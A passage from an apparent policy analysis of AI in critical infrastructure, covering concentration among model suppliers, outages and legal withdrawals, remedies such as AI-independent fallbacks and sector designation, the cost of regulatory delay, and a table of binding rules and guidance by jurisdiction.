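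The market for language models is concentrated. In *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover*, Mukkamala cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 88% of companies' use of language models through online interfaces. He puts the three largest cloud providers' share of spending on cloud infrastructure at roughly 67%. Mukkamala runs a security company, and his figures cover businesses in general. An infrastructure operator whose software vendor uses these suppliers' models may depend on them without knowing it.

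ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of around two to three hours in early September 2026. In that time, the solar agent would have missed between 33 and 50 decisions, and a backup contract with another of the three companies might not have helped.

The second failure was legal. According to TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks*, an opinion piece by a security company's founder, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users from two new models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell where its users were, so it withdrew the models from everyone for two and a half weeks. An operator couldn't have safely replaced the model in that time, because a new one would first need 50 days in shadow mode. Running a model on the operator's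 own computers would protect against both kinds of interruption, but not against a fault that every copy of the model contains.

#### Proposed remedies

Pendleton and colleagues add in the Carnegie paper that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, while the companies that supply them increasingly need AI. After a blackout, the data centre running a grid operator's restoration software might have no power. Operators should therefore be able to restart without any AI service.

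The Carnegie paper compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they are still struggling to contain. Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to apply lessons from earlier technologies before AI is so embedded that mistakes become too expensive to correct. The argument about timing is persuasive for control systems, which often stay in service for decades. The solar company could insist on replaceable models and a working fallback in its first contract, but would find it much harder to add them once its staff and software depended on one supplier.

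Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argues that existing frameworks don't adequately manage risks across the whole AI sector and proposes that the US government designate the sector as critical infrastructure. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) explains that CISA would lead on cybersecurity and that the designation would open up federal resources. It adds that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because other departments already play a large part in AI policy.

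A designation wouldn't by itself show which power lines and waterworks use the same AI model. techUK wants the British government to map where infrastructure operators use AI and who is responsible for it. This seems the most useful first step, because an authority needs the map before it can do anything else about a shared fault. It could then ask a supplier to update 5% of sites a week before the rest, or run an exercise in which every operator that uses a certain model loses it at the same time.

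### The objection that more rules cause delay

Extra rules can also keep useful systems out of service. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, commissioned by the British government, blames part of the industry's high costs and delays on a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. It also criticises regulators and companies for putting process ahead of outcome. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026.

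Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that autonomous waste sorting could save more than £400 million and remove people from harm. If paperwork delays a sorter that works, the saving is postponed and people keep doing the dangerous job by hand. The authority would benefit from the technology, but delay would still leave people in danger even if the true saving were much smaller.

The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports the designation in the United States but warns against using it to slow deployment. It favors flexible limits based on outcomes over rigid checklists, which quickly become obsolete. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), responds more directly to the concern about slowing deployment. Jackson measures the benefit of AI as its gains minus the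 harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this measure, a country that prepares well for failures could overtake one that adopted the technology first. Jackson supports this with scenarios rather than measurements, so the paper shows that caution could be beneficial but not how much is justified.

The burden of a rule depends largely on whether it requires work that the operator should do anyway. A 30-day review of the solar company's test plan would add about a ninth to a 270-day trial, but the reviewer might find a missing test case. Requirements to keep logs and rehearse a stop would add little cost, because the company needs both for its own protection. Writing the same safety argument in different formats for an AI authority, an energy regulator and an insurer would add cost without making the line safer. The Commission's new power to limit overlapping duties could reduce such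 duplication, provided the remaining law is as strict as the one it replaces.

### Binding rules and guidance by sector

The table separates what an operator must do from what regulators and standards bodies recommend.

| Jurisdiction and sector | Binding | Guidance or voluntary | Position on learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic | AI Act duties for safety components from 2 December 2027; existing sector laws already apply | Harmonised standards, once available | Allowed after the provider's own assessment, with effective human oversight |
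| EU: aviation (EASA) | Aircraft certification | AI guidance of 2024; specifications proposed in November 2025 | Guidance covers assistance and human-AI teamwork, not advanced automation |
| UK: nuclear (ONR) | Site licence, safety case, risks as low as reasonably practicable | Sandbox findings; joint principles with the US and Canadian regulators | Case by case; no formal position from the sandbox |
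| UK: energy (Ofgem) | Company licences and industry codes | AI guidance, updated in May 2026; sandbox pilot | Sandbox results don't count as approval |
| US: nuclear (NRC) | Plant licence, approval of significant changes, licensed operators | AI plan for 2023 to 2027; joint principles with the UK and Canada | The plan describes full autonomy but doesn't approve it |
| US: high-voltage grid (NERC) | Reliability and cybersecurity standards, certified operators | Technical papers | General duties apply to AI as to other software |
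| US: aviation (FAA) | Aircraft certification | AI safety roadmap of 2024 | Step by step, starting with lower-risk uses |
| US and partner countries: all OT (CISA) | None from the joint guidance | Joint guidance of December 2025 | Advises operators to limit active control without a person in the loop |
| International: IEC standards | Only where a law, licence or contract requires them | IEC 61508, IEC 61511 and IEC 62443 | Best suited to AI that stays outside the safety function |
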